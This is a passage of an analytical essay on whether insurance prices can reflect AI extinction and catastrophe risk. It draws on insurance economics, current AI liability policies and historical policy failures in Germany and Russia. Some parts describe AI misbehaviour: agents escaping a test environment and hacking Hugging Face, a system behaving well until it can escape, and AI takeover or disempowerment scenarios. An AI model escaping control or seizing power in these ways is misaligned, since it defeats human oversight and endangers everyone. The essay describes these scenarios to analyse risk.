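where U′ is the good that one extra dollar does. This is negative whenever the price is above zero and extinction is less than certain. Each extra dollar of cover makes the buyer worse off, starting with the first, so the best amount to buy is none. At a price of exactly zero the buyer would not care either way.

Someone with $100,000, for example, could buy $100,000 of cover for $1,000, at the naive rate of 1 per cent. In the 99 cases out of 100 where people survive, she would have $99,000 instead of $100,000. In the remaining case she would gain nothing, because she could not spend the payout.

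D has dropped out of the second expression, so somebody who regards extinction as a thousand times worse than her own death will buy the same amount of cover as somebody who doesn't mind it at all. Demand for insurance depends on how much good a payout would do after the loss, which may be none, no matter how terrible the loss is.

### Insurance for things that money can't replace

Everyday insurance has a milder form of the same gap between the size of a loss and the usefulness of money afterward. In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, Cook and Graham (1977) worked out how much cover people would buy for things that have no substitute on the market, such as family snapshots, good health or the life of a child. In their model, a buyer who can get insurance at exactly the fair premium chooses the amount of cover at which an extra dollar does equal good with and without the loss.

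For a car that the owner can replace, this means full cover, which leaves her as well off after the loss as before it. For an irreplaceable thing that is "normal", she buys less than full cover and may insure only the money she would lose with it. Cook and Graham called an irreplaceable thing normal if its owner would pay more to keep it as she grew richer, and they couldn't think of a clear example of the opposite kind. In their example of partial cover, a household insures each member for that person's net contribution to its finances, plus the cost of a funeral. By this reckoning the household would want a negative amount of insurance on a dependent child, who costs more than they bring in, even though the parents would mind losing the child.

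Less than no insurance means a bet that the loss won't happen. One of Cook and Graham's examples lets the usefulness of money after the loss be any fraction of its usefulness otherwise. Applying it to a person with $100,000, a 1 per cent chance of the loss and fair odds gives these results:

| Good done by a dollar after the loss, compared with a dollar at the same wealth without it | Money the person would choose to have after the loss | Money the person would choose to have otherwise |
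|---|---|---|
| The same | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| One half | about $50,250 | about $100,500 |
| One tenth | about $10,090 | about $100,910 |
| None (the limit) | $0 | about $101,010 |

The less useful money is after the loss, the more of it the person shifts to the outcome where the loss doesn't happen. People do something similar when they buy an annuity, which pays an income only while they live. A person with no dependants may reasonably buy an annuity and no life insurance, because money is no use to her after she dies. In the last row, the person agrees to give up everything she owns if the loss happens, in return for about $1,010 more if it doesn't.

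Extinction belongs in the last row, just outside Cook and Graham's general theory, which assumes that an extra dollar always does at least a little good. The trade in that row needs a partner who will pay about $1,010 now for a promise of $100,000 after everyone is dead, and nobody would want that promise. Cook and Graham note in a footnote that fair odds are possible only if there is a large group of potential insurers whose total wealth is the same whether or not the loss occurs. An individual death leaves that total almost unchanged, but extinction leaves no insurers and no wealth. The person would like to hold a negative amount of cover against extinction, but has nobody to trade with and so holds none.

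Cook and Graham also showed why the amount of cover someone buys is a poor guide to how much she dreads the loss. They defined the ransom as the most she would pay to avoid the loss for certain, and the compensation as the least she would accept in exchange for it, which may be infinite when the loss is her own life. For a normal irreplaceable thing, the cover she buys at fair odds is smaller than the ransom, while the value she puts on small reductions in the risk lies between the ransom and the compensation. A buyer can therefore want no insurance against extinction and still be willing to pay a great deal to make it less likely.

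### Insurers that may not pay

The result of zero cover doesn't depend on money being useless after extinction. It also follows from the fact that the money would never arrive. Neil Doherty and Harris Schlesinger studied unreliable insurers in *Rational Insurance Purchasing* (1990), and Peter and Ying (2017), in *Optimal Insurance Demand when Contract Nonperformance Risk is Perceived as Ambiguous*, set out their model. A buyer with wealth W faces a loss L with probability p, and pays a premium P for cover of I. If the loss happens, the insurer pays with probability r and otherwise pays nothing. The buyer's expected utility is

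(1 − p) × U(W − P) + p × r × U(W − P − L + I) + p × (1 − r) × U(W − P − L)

The last term is the worst outcome. The buyer has suffered the loss, lost the premium as well, and would have done better without the policy. When r is 1 the term vanishes and the model describes ordinary insurance. When r is 0, as for extinction, the middle term vanishes instead:

(1 − p) × U(W − P) + p × U(W − P − L)

The cover, I, no longer appears, and the premium, P, only reduces the buyer's wealth, so the buyer does best when P is zero, which means buying nothing. This result does not require a separate utility function for the loss state, because even a buyer who could somehow enjoy money after an extinction would refuse a policy that was certain not to pay.

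Between these extremes, people buy unreliable insurance if the price reflects the risk of not being paid. If an insurer pays half of all claims and charges half as much, the policy is still worth something to a cautious buyer. Schlesinger and Schulenburg found that such a buyer would want full cover only if the insurer were certain to pay and charged the fair premium. As r falls towards zero, the fair premium and the buyer's gain from the policy fall too, but the cost of paperwork does not. Once r is low enough, though still above zero, that cost exceeds the gain and the buyer stops buying insurance.

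The best amount of insurance does not always rise with risk aversion if the insurer may not pay. Schlesinger and Schulenburg calculated the best cover for buyers with different degrees of risk aversion, assuming a 20 per cent chance of loss and a 30 per cent loading. When the insurer was certain to pay, the best cover rose steadily with risk aversion, from 52 to 95 per cent of the loss. When the insurer left one loss in ten unpaid, it rose to about 77 per cent and then fell. The most risk-averse buyers bought less than moderately risk-averse ones because they cared most about the outcome in which they lose both the insured property and the premium. Schlesinger and Schulenburg warned against making too much of this, since it appeared only at levels of risk aversion and non-payment that they thought unrealistic. That caveat does not apply when the insurer is certain not to pay, because the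 best cover is then zero at every level of risk aversion.

People seem to dislike unreliable insurance even more than the model implies. In a 1997 survey by Peter Wakker, Richard Thaler and Amos Tversky, participants wanted more than 20 per cent off the premium to accept a 1 per cent chance that the insurer would not pay. Peter and Ying add that buyers rarely know how likely an insurer is not to pay, and calculate that a buyer who dislikes that uncertainty will buy less cover than one who knows the odds. Both findings suggest that real buyers would reject a policy that was merely likely to fail, and an extinction policy is certain to fail.

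A sale could still happen if the buyer made a mistake. In *Optimal Insurance With Divergent Beliefs About Insurer Total Default Risk* (2003), J. David Cummins and Olivier Mahul considered a buyer and an insurer who disagree about the chance that the insurer will collapse and pay nothing. A buyer who is more optimistic than the insurer about its solvency should, given her beliefs, buy more than a dollar of cover for each extra dollar of loss above the deductible (the first part of a loss, which she bears herself). An executive who had never thought about who would pay out after an extinction would be an extreme case of such optimism, and might consider $1 million a bargain for $1 trillion of cover. That price would reflect his oversight, and a rival insurer could still win his business by charging less.

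Extinction insurance would have no market price if buyers and sellers understood the policy, even though its fair premium is a definite number. The lowest premium any insurer would accept is the cost of its paperwork, $50,000 in the example, and the most any buyer would pay is nothing.

Companies also buy insurance for reasons that have little to do with the payout, so they could end up paying for an extinction policy. Trout explains that large firms that could absorb their own losses often want the insurer's help with handling claims and preventing accidents. A developer might also need a certificate of insurance to satisfy a law or a customer. If it paid $5 million a year for these reasons, and the insurer sent engineers to inspect its laboratories, the money could be well spent. But the premium would be the price of the inspections and the certificate, and the insurer would charge the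 same whether its managers thought the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in two.

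## Reading the policies now sold for AI risk

In late 2026, a developer can buy a limited amount of insurance against AI accidents. To interpret the price, a reader needs to know the policy's limit, trigger, exclusions and term. Together these determine which outcomes the insurer expects to pay for, and only those outcomes can affect the premium.

### Limit, trigger, exclusions and term

Suppose an AI company pays $2 million a year for a policy with a limit of $50 million. The premium is 4 per cent of the limit, but that doesn't mean the insurer expects a 4 per cent chance of disaster. If half the premium is loading, the amount charged above expected claims, the insurer expects to pay out $1 million a year. That could reflect a 2 per cent chance of a $50 million claim or a 20 per cent chance of a $5 million claim. The premium also doesn't show how bad the worst accidents could be, because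 the insurer would pay $50 million whether the damage was $50 million or $50 billion.

A policy's trigger is the event that obliges the insurer to pay. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy for smaller American businesses from January 1, 2027, with a defined "AI Incident" as its trigger. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy will cover incidents in which AI systems exceed their authority, act without required approval, expose data or produce inaccurate or unsafe output.

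The choice of trigger also affects whose policy pays. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, explains that a victim's cyber policy typically covers unauthorised access whether a person or a program was responsible. The operator of the agents may not be covered, because its own cyber policy will not automatically cover attacks on other companies, and its cover for professional errors generally requires somebody to allege a wrongful act by the operator. If such attacks became more likely, insurers would have a clear reason to raise premiums for potential victims, but less reason to raise them for operators.

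Exclusions remove outcomes that the trigger would otherwise include. Some AI policies cover only a model listed in the policy ("declared and scheduled"), and only for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Such an exclusion could remove much of the coverage, since Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes that developers cannot fully control any given output.

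These policies usually last a year, whereas published estimates of extinction risk often cover decades. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century would be about 0.18 per cent a year if the risk were constant. Comparing a yearly premium with a probability for a whole century would be a mistake even for a risk that insurers could pay for.

The table applies the four terms to an invented one-year policy. The policy has a $50 million limit, pays when a listed AI model injures outsiders or costs them money, and does not exclude extinction.

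| Outcome | What the insurer pays | Effect on the premium |
|---|---|---|
| A listed model's bad advice costs a client $3 million | $3 million | Raises it |
| A listed model causes $5 billion of damage | $50 million | Raises it only as much as a $50 million accident would |
| A new model, not on the list, causes $3 million of damage | Nothing | None |
| A listed model causes an accident after the policy expires | Nothing | None this year |
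| A listed model kills everyone | Nothing, because nobody can claim | None |

### Limits and claims in late 2026

Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), offers up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The Washington think tank CSIS puts the top limits for specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). OpenAI may have had as much as $300 million of cover for AI risks, although the figures were in dispute, according to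 Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025).

Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, which is 400 times Munich Re's limit. The two figures are compatible because Trout was estimating a maximum, while Lewin-Smith was describing what insurers will sell for AI liabilities now.

Anthropic could easily pay a $50 million claim itself. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to figures in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. According to the Wall Street Journal, big developers buy small policies to reassure regulators and investors, because a policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and accepted some of it. Insurers often price these policies by running simulations to see how likely a model is to make errors, so the premium mostly reflects error rates in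 tests, plus whatever the outside assessment is worth to the buyer.

Claims have been modest so far. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (November 2026) summarised a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, which was tracking claims worth millions of euros. These included claims over allegedly defective AI safety systems in vehicles and misleading statements to shareholders about AI. Allianz thought such cases could easily cost the industry around $100 million in total. It also argued that confirmed losses understate the problem, partly because insurers may record AI losses as cyber or product claims. Even if the true total were 100 times higher, it would include only losses that people survived to report.

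### Silent cover and the new exclusions

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither expressly covers nor excludes it. Trout and colleagues describe this risk as unpriced, so the premium for an ordinary business policy may not reflect even the risk of small AI accidents.

Insurers have begun to remove AI from these policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three that insurers can add to a general liability policy:

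- CG 40 47 removes injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel;
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury;
- CG 35 08 removes injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and completed work.

Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Filing an exclusion lets an insurer use it, but some may never do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called the exclusions a "backward step" and says it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them.

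When an insurer adds CG 40 47 to a policy, it stops covering deaths caused by generative AI, so the fair premium should fall by the amount it expected to pay for them. Extinction accounts for none of that reduction, because the insurer was never going to pay for it. For the same reason, an insurer could remove an exclusion for extinction at no cost.

The exclusions that matter more to insurers concern losses shared by many customers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concluded that the clearest new problem for insurers is the accumulation risk that arises because many companies depend on a few underlying models. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of those models for now. Leung and colleagues recorded what insurers publicly claim to cover,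 and they warn that a count based on contract wording would find substantially less coverage.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its stock market listing, published on October 26, 2026, that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to provide cover to match, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also warned that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, and so face "potentially significant uninsured losses", according to National Law Review.

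*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in the same filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The insurance warning is about size and expertise, which insurers could in principle acquire, so it does not show that they examined extinction and found it too expensive. It also assumes that Anthropic and the people it had harmed would still exist, because Anthropic would have to pay any uninsured loss itself.

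Companies write these sections defensively, so a statement that insurers "may" lack capacity is weak evidence of how much they could cover. Insurers' and brokers' comments to the Wall Street Journal are stronger evidence, and they also suggest that capacity may be lacking. Bloomberg Law's article on the filing comes closer to the argument about extinction. It says insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI does harm on a civilisational scale, then turns to the severe accidents that companies can insure.

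### A tower of cover for AI catastrophes

Trout and colleagues want insurance to reach much larger disasters. They sketch a coverage tower, an arrangement in which each layer starts paying when a loss has used up the layer below. They call its proportions illustrative and leave a full treatment to a later paper. It has four layers:

- **Insurers** pay first, up to the limits in their contracts. Trout and colleagues think that businesses using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing.
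- **An industry mutual** comes next, through which the leading AI developers would insure one another. It could pay until its reserves and whatever its members had agreed to contribute ran out.
- **Catastrophe bonds** pay next, up to the sum that investors have placed in trust. In cyber insurance, such bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cover.
- **The state** absorbs the excess, up to whatever it has promised and can raise.

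To see what each layer's premium would measure, suppose that in any year there is a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion AI disaster, a 0.1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion one, and no chance of both. These figures and the sizes of the layers are invented.

| Layer | Losses it covers | Pays after a $10 billion disaster | Pays after a $1 trillion disaster | Pays after extinction | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
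| Insurers | First $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $0 | $22 million |
| Mutual | $2 billion to $20 billion | $8 billion | $18 billion | $0 | $98 million |
| Catastrophe bonds | $20 billion to $25 billion | $0 | $5 billion | $0 | $5 million |
| State | Above $25 billion | $0 | $975 billion | $0 | $975 million |

The private layers have a combined fair premium of $125 million. If the chance of the $1 trillion disaster doubled, that premium would rise by only $25 million, although the expected damage would nearly double, from $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion a year. The state would bear almost all the difference. Unless it charged for its guarantee, premiums would leave out most of the danger from the largest survivable disasters. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could ask the industry for contributions in return for the guarantee.

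The state's layer could cover very large losses. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion for the United States alone, 400 times the size of the private layers in the example, and American courts and the dollar survived the pandemic. But a bigger guarantee would change only the columns for disasters that leave somebody to pay. If the state promised $1 quadrillion, every entry in the extinction column would still be zero. Raising the chance of extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, with the other risks unchanged, would not raise any of the four premiums.

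### Whether insurers could make extinction less likely

Trout and colleagues accept that nobody can insure against extinction, but they think that insuring related, survivable harms may help control the risk. For example, an insurer that would have to pay if an AI system escaped its developer's control and shut down a power grid might demand audits, monitoring and stronger containment. Those precautions might also prevent an escape that would kill everyone.

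Trout's 2025 article explains when insurance makes policyholders safer. Insurance can make them more careless because somebody else will pay for their losses, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by making policyholders bear part of each loss, charging riskier ones more, inspecting them, refusing claims after gross negligence and paying for safety research. If these measures outweigh the carelessness, insurance reduces harm. Trout expects it to work particularly well for catastrophes that harm people other than the insured company's customers, because market pressure does less to prevent those.

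This claim about incentives does not require the premium to include a price for extinction, as the earlier $20 billion policy shows. With a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.5 per cent chance of a survivable catastrophe, its fair premium was $99 million. If better containment halved both risks, the fair premium would fall to about $49.8 million, giving the developer a good reason to install it. If the containment halved only the survivable risk, the premium would fall slightly further, to $49.5 million, so the whole discount is for preventing survivable catastrophes.

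If another safeguard halved the chance of extinction and did nothing else, the fair premium would rise slightly, from $99 million to $99.5 million, because the insurer would pay claims in a few more possible futures. The insurer would have no financial reason to demand this safeguard, and the developer would get no discount for it. Insurance can therefore reduce the risk of extinction only through precautions that also prevent losses the insurer would pay for. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape for good might cause no claims beforehand, so insurers would have little reason to press for changes.

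Insurers have a mixed record on improving safety in other industries. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, and Trout and colleagues credit the mutual insurer Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited with a critical role in how the nuclear industry polices itself. But CSIS found that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security.

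Insurers also have little influence over a developer that can easily do without a $50 million policy. They may have more over its executives, who rely on directors' and officers' insurance to protect them from personal liability. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny that cover over a safety issue reported inside the company. Trout doubts that insurers would do all they could to make AI developers safer without the mandate he proposes. He would also bar developers from meeting the mandate through a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it.

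## Applying the test to a collapse that some people survive

Extinction leaves nobody to make a claim, so an extinction policy fails whatever happens to the courts and the insurers. After a collapse there would be survivors with real losses, and some of them would hold policies. Whether a premium could price their risk depends on what else is left. A government, its courts and its money can disappear in one country while the neighbours carry on, but in a total collapse they disappear everywhere.

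### What the survivors would still have

Suppose a war destroys every government and one person in ten survives. A farmer has lost her husband and her house, but she still has the life and fire policies that covered them, so she is a claimant. She could prove her losses, although no registrar remains to certify the death. But she has no court to go to, and the insurer's bonds are worthless.

Some of the insurer's staff might also survive and want to pay a surviving policyholder, but they would have no money that anyone accepted. If the company owned a warehouse full of grain, nobody could make the staff share it with policyholders, and they would have their own families to feed.

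| Condition | Regional collapse | Total collapse | If civilization later recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable loss | Yes, if papers or witnesses get out | Survivors know what they lost, but no official can certify it | Harder each year, as witnesses die and papers rot |
| Claimant | Survivors and refugees | Survivors | Survivors or their heirs |
| Court | Abroad | None | A new one, which might not honour old contracts |
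| Solvent payer, sound money | Abroad | None | Doubtful |

### Two premiums

For a collapse with survivors, the fair premium needs one more factor than it does for a house fire:

Fair premium = chance of the collapse × promised sum × chance that the payment is enforced and still has value

Take a shopkeeper in a country whose state has a 2 per cent chance of falling apart in any year. She buys a policy from a London insurer that promises $100,000, in dollars and under English law, if that happens. Suppose half of such policyholders would manage to escape, prove their claim and collect. Then:

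2% × $100,000 × 50% = $1,000

If the chance of collapse doubled, the fair premium would double too, so this premium does respond to the risk. But a reader who estimated that chance by dividing the premium by the limit would get 1 per cent, half the real figure, because $1,000 is also the fair premium for a 1 per cent risk on which every policyholder collects.

Now suppose the policy covers a total collapse, with a chance of 0.1 per cent a year:

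0.1% × $100,000 × 0% = $0

The answer is still zero if the chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. A policy covering both events would cost about $1,000, all of it for the regional one.

Exclusions can also reduce the regional premium. Almost all property insurance excludes war damage, according to *The Insurance Industry and the Economies of Central and Eastern Europe, 1918-1945* (2011), a study by New York State's Holocaust Claims Processing Office. Since states often collapse in wars, a shopkeeper with an ordinary property policy might get nothing even if the insurer is solvent and a court in a nearby country still works.

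### German policies in 1923

A policy can also fail while the insurer and the courts are working normally. In July 1914 a dollar bought 4.2 German marks. By 15 November 1923 it bought 4.2 trillion, after the government had printed money to pay striking workers in the occupied Ruhr. A life policy for 10,000 marks had been worth about $2,400 before the war. An insurer that paid it in full on 15 November 1923 paid less than a hundred-millionth of a dollar.

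Most German insurers survived the hyperinflation of 1923. In *Die deutsche Versicherung im Jahre 1923* (1923), a review of the year in the Hamburg economic weekly *Wirtschaftsdienst*, Friedrich Hasselmann recorded no serious collapses and judged that nearly all the well-run companies had ended the year sounder than they began it. So most of the test's conditions held, since people could prove deaths, heirs could claim, and the companies were still there to pay. But Hasselmann called insurance in marks a contradiction in terms.

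*Inflation and Life Insurance* (Gold, 1956), a paper for American actuaries, describes how German life companies tried to cut the cost of running their old policies. They moved customers to annual premiums, offered bonuses to those who would cancel, and in the end sometimes stopped collecting premiums. Gold notes that in some countries collecting a premium had cost more than the premium was worth.

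German insurers found replacements for the mark because other countries still had sound money. They wrote policies in foreign currencies, in "gold marks" tied to the dollar, or in marks adjusted by an index. Some life companies linked policies to the price of rye or coal and could partly back them with bonds linked to the same goods. Dutch and English insurers also won business in Germany. Hasselmann attributed this partly to customers wanting their security outside the country.

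In a total collapse there would be no dollar to switch to and no Dutch insurer. Gold wrote that the conditions that make people want policies payable in gold or foreign money may also leave a government unable to honour its obligations, "even in gold". He also thought no insurer could guarantee both a sum of money and what it would buy. A premium for a fixed sum therefore never fully prices the risk that the money loses its value, even where the claim itself is secure.

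### Russian policyholders in New York and London

Russians who had bought life insurance from American companies seemed better placed than the Germans, because their insurers were solvent and beyond the reach of the revolution. The Equitable Life Assurance Society had sold policies in Russia under a licence from the Tsar's government. It kept enough assets there to cover them and pledged all its property worldwide as a guarantee. In December 1918 the Soviet government made insurance a state monopoly, and in November 1919 it cancelled all life policies. According to Time's *Foreign News*, the government seized $20 million of Equitable's assets, and some 6,000 Russians had policies with the company.

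The first big obstacle for those who sued in New York was a 1926 state law that froze all lawsuits on Russian policies until 30 days after the United States recognised the Soviet government, which might never have happened. Heinrich Sliosberg, a Russian lawyer who had once been New York Life's attorney in Russia, challenged the law. Jewish Daily Bulletin's *Court Renders Important Decision in Case of Heinrich Sliosberg* reported that the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, struck it down. One of the judges remarked that the delay might give the insurer a defence it did not yet have.

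Policyholders who sued in London had mixed results. In *Buerger v. New York Life* (1927), the Court of Appeal held that the Soviet decrees had not cancelled policies with foreign insurers, but the two judges in the majority relied on the policyholder's expert on Russian law, whom nobody had contradicted. Two years later, in *Perry v. Equitable*, another judge declined to follow them and the policyholder lost.

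In New York, a policyholder named Bermant initially succeeded with a claim against a Russian insurer. The state's insurance superintendent had the insurer's remaining assets, and money was left over after the American creditors had been paid. The New York Court of Appeals (1931) held that Bermant's claim was provable, and a referee valued his 5,921 rubles at $3,049.31, almost exactly the prewar exchange rate.

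Then, in November 1933, the United States recognised the Soviet government. The judgment that followed, *Dougherty v. Equitable Life Assurance Society of United States* (Crane, 1934), decided 26 test cases against the policyholders for two separate reasons.

One was the contract, because each policy required the parties to settle disputes under Russian law in Russian courts. American courts now had to treat the Soviet decrees as valid from the start, so the policies had ended in 1919. Equitable's pledge of all its property did not help, because it guaranteed only what the company owed under Russian law, which was nothing. American recognition of the Soviet government had created the defence that the judge in Sliosberg's case had foreseen.

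Crane also held that the company owed rubles, even if the policies were still in force. The Soviet government had replaced every 50 billion old rubles with one new ruble, worth about 51 cents, through a series of currency reforms. At that rate, a policy for 10,000 rubles, worth $5,100 in 1914, came to about a ten-millionth of a dollar. The lower courts had let policyholders recover at the value of the new gold-backed ruble. Crane thought they should not win in New York "what they could not get in Russia". He set Bermant's case aside because nobody in that case had properly contested the evidence about the ruble.

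The policyholders lost, despite having living claimants, a working court and a solvent insurer, because their policies tied the claims to the law and money of Russia, which had come under Soviet rule. Crane distinguished claims on contracts made outside Russia, such as a deposit in a New York bank, which the Soviet decrees could not affect. The London insurer's policy in the example above is in dollars and under English law for this reason.

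Russia is an imperfect guide to a regional collapse, because one working state replaced another. Crane stressed that the Soviet government was "no body of bandits". If Russia had been left with no government, an American court would have had no decrees to respect, which might have helped the policyholders, though they would still have been holding rubles. Those still in Russia were also stuck there. According to Time, a Soviet agent told one policyholder that he might be able to collect from the company in America but, as a Soviet citizen, could not leave. In the formula, all these obstacles lower the chance that a payment is enforced.

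Insurers with people and money abroad can outlive their own state. The *Russian Reinsurance Company Case* concerns a company that the Soviet government nationalised in 1918, after the revolution had driven seven of its eight directors into exile. The exiled directors kept holding board meetings in Paris, and the company had funds on deposit in New York, but a total collapse would leave an insurer no refuge in either city.

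### Whether a claim could revive

Survivors of a total collapse might rebuild and one day reopen a court. Could the farmer's granddaughter then take the tin box to a judge?

Claims do sometimes revive after decades. In the 1990s, half a century after the Holocaust, governments, Jewish organisations and insurers set up an international commission to settle unpaid Holocaust-era policies. One estimate, given to Congress in 2008, was that only 23 per cent of victims' policies had been subject to restitution, leaving $18 billion unpaid. The Holocaust Claims Processing Office doubted that so much could remain unpaid, and thought nobody could estimate the number accurately. Despite the destruction, conditions for recovering claims were favourable, because many of the insurers were still trading, some of their files had survived, and courts and governments in other countries could put pressure on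 them.

Even when a state recovers, it may not restore what a policy was worth. Austria's highest court, the Oberster Gerichtshof, refused in *RS OGH 1925/5/26 1Ob441/25* (1925) to let a life policy be revalued after the country's inflation. After the currency reform of 1948, a bill in the West German Bundestag did include life insurance in its list of old savings, but that was a new legislature's decision, and premiums paid before the war had not entitled policyholders to it.

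So a revived claim is worth little, though more than nothing. Suppose the chance of a total collapse is 0.1 per cent a year and the policy promises $100,000. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that civilization recovers within the lifetime of an heir, that a new court then honours one policy in 100, and that the payment keeps a tenth of its original value. These figures are invented and probably overstate the claim's value.

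0.1% × $100,000 × 20% × 1% × 10% = $0.02

The argument about extinction does not apply exactly to a collapse that some people survive, because this premium does in principle track the risk. If the chance of total collapse rose to 10 per cent, the premium would rise to $2. But no underwriter could pick out $2 in a premium that also covers paperwork and regional disasters. The buyer should value the claim even less than the insurer does, because the money would come decades after the winter in which she needed it.

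### Food, seed, tools and knowledge

Grain in her own barn would help the farmer that winter. The German policies linked to rye were still promises that somebody had to honour and a court might have had to enforce. She needs no adjuster, judge or insurer to use rye she already owns, although without police she may have to hide or defend it. The same goes for seed, hand tools, medicines, and printed instructions for purifying water or setting a bone.

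Stores of this kind already work in regional disasters. The seed vault on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen holds duplicates from crop collections around the world. In 2015 a research centre that had lost access to its seed bank near Aleppo, Syria, withdrew some of its duplicates and began growing a new collection elsewhere.

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished buying insurance from two things people can do for themselves. Self-insurance reduces the size of a loss, as a sprinkler does in a fire, and self-protection reduces the chance of one, as keeping petrol away from the stove does. They found that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so people who can buy cover cheaply tend to spend less on limiting the damage. Market cover for a total collapse is worth about two cents, which leaves people to limit the damage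 themselves. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, make a similar point about Americans without health insurance, whose position depends partly on what they can do outside the insurance market.

Stores cost money, and somebody looking for the price of collapse might be tempted to use that cost. Suppose a year's dried food costs the farmer $2,000 and keeps for 20 years, so it costs her $100 a year. Suppose too that having the food after a collapse would be worth as much to her as $500,000 today. She should buy it if

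chance of collapse × $500,000 > $100

which is true whenever she thinks the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. At 1 in 1,000 the food is worth $500 a year to her, and at 1 in 10 it is worth $50,000 a year. She pays $100 in both cases, because that is what it costs to grow, dry and pack the food.

Her purchase does reveal a little. Someone who knew the $500,000 figure, and knew that she had no other use for the food, could infer that she thinks the chance is more than 1 in 5,000, but hardly anyone would know either. People also store food for floods, strikes and power cuts, and some just like a full larder. If she came to think that collapse was very likely, she would probably buy a second year's food and perhaps a well, so her total spending could rise with her fears. But it would stop rising once more supplies did her no more good, however high the risk went.

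A large enough food store could also reduce the chance of extinction, because a few thousand people in a well-stocked refuge might outlive a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone. The food would be self-insurance for them, since it reduces what they lose in a collapse, and self-protection for humanity, since it makes extinction less likely. The cost would again be that of the food, the digging and the upkeep.

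## Applying the test to survival without control

After a total collapse, survivors would have claims but no court to take them to. If people instead survived but lost control, courts could stay open and banks solvent. A claim might still be paid in money people could spend, so the fair premium need not be zero. But whoever had taken control would have some influence over which claims were paid.

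### How people could lose control and survive

In the most dramatic form of disempowerment, AI systems seize power and leave people alive. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect that companies able to build human-level AI will, by default, build systems with goals people don't want, which would bring people and AI systems into conflict. If the AI systems won, they might kill everyone, keep people as workers, or leave them alone on land the systems had no use for.

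People could also lose control slowly, without anybody seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need them. Workers have received around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. If AI systems did this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters, as in some states funded by oil.

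Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Neither outcome requires an AI system to plan a takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, so estimating the probability of gradual disempowerment partly means forecasting that progress.

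A small group of people could also rule permanently through AI systems that obeyed them. Dictators have always needed soldiers and clerks, who can refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could remove this check. In the comments on *on owning galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that the head of an AI company could seize power this way, because he would have to replace his safety researchers with loyal and extremely competent people, then spend months changing the company's models without anyone alerting the government. Another reader replied that Stalin had risen largely by appointing loyal people.

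The four conditions for an insurance payment come out differently in each case.

| Condition | AI systems seize power | People lose influence gradually | A small group rules through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable loss | Probably | Hard to date or measure | Probably, though the rulers may deny it |
| Claimant | Survivors | Almost everyone | Everyone outside the group |
| Court | May answer to the AI systems | Open, but harder and harder for people to use | May answer to the group |
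| Solvent payer, sound money | Perhaps the AI systems themselves | Perhaps richer than today's insurers | Perhaps the group itself |

### Naming the event and the wrongdoer

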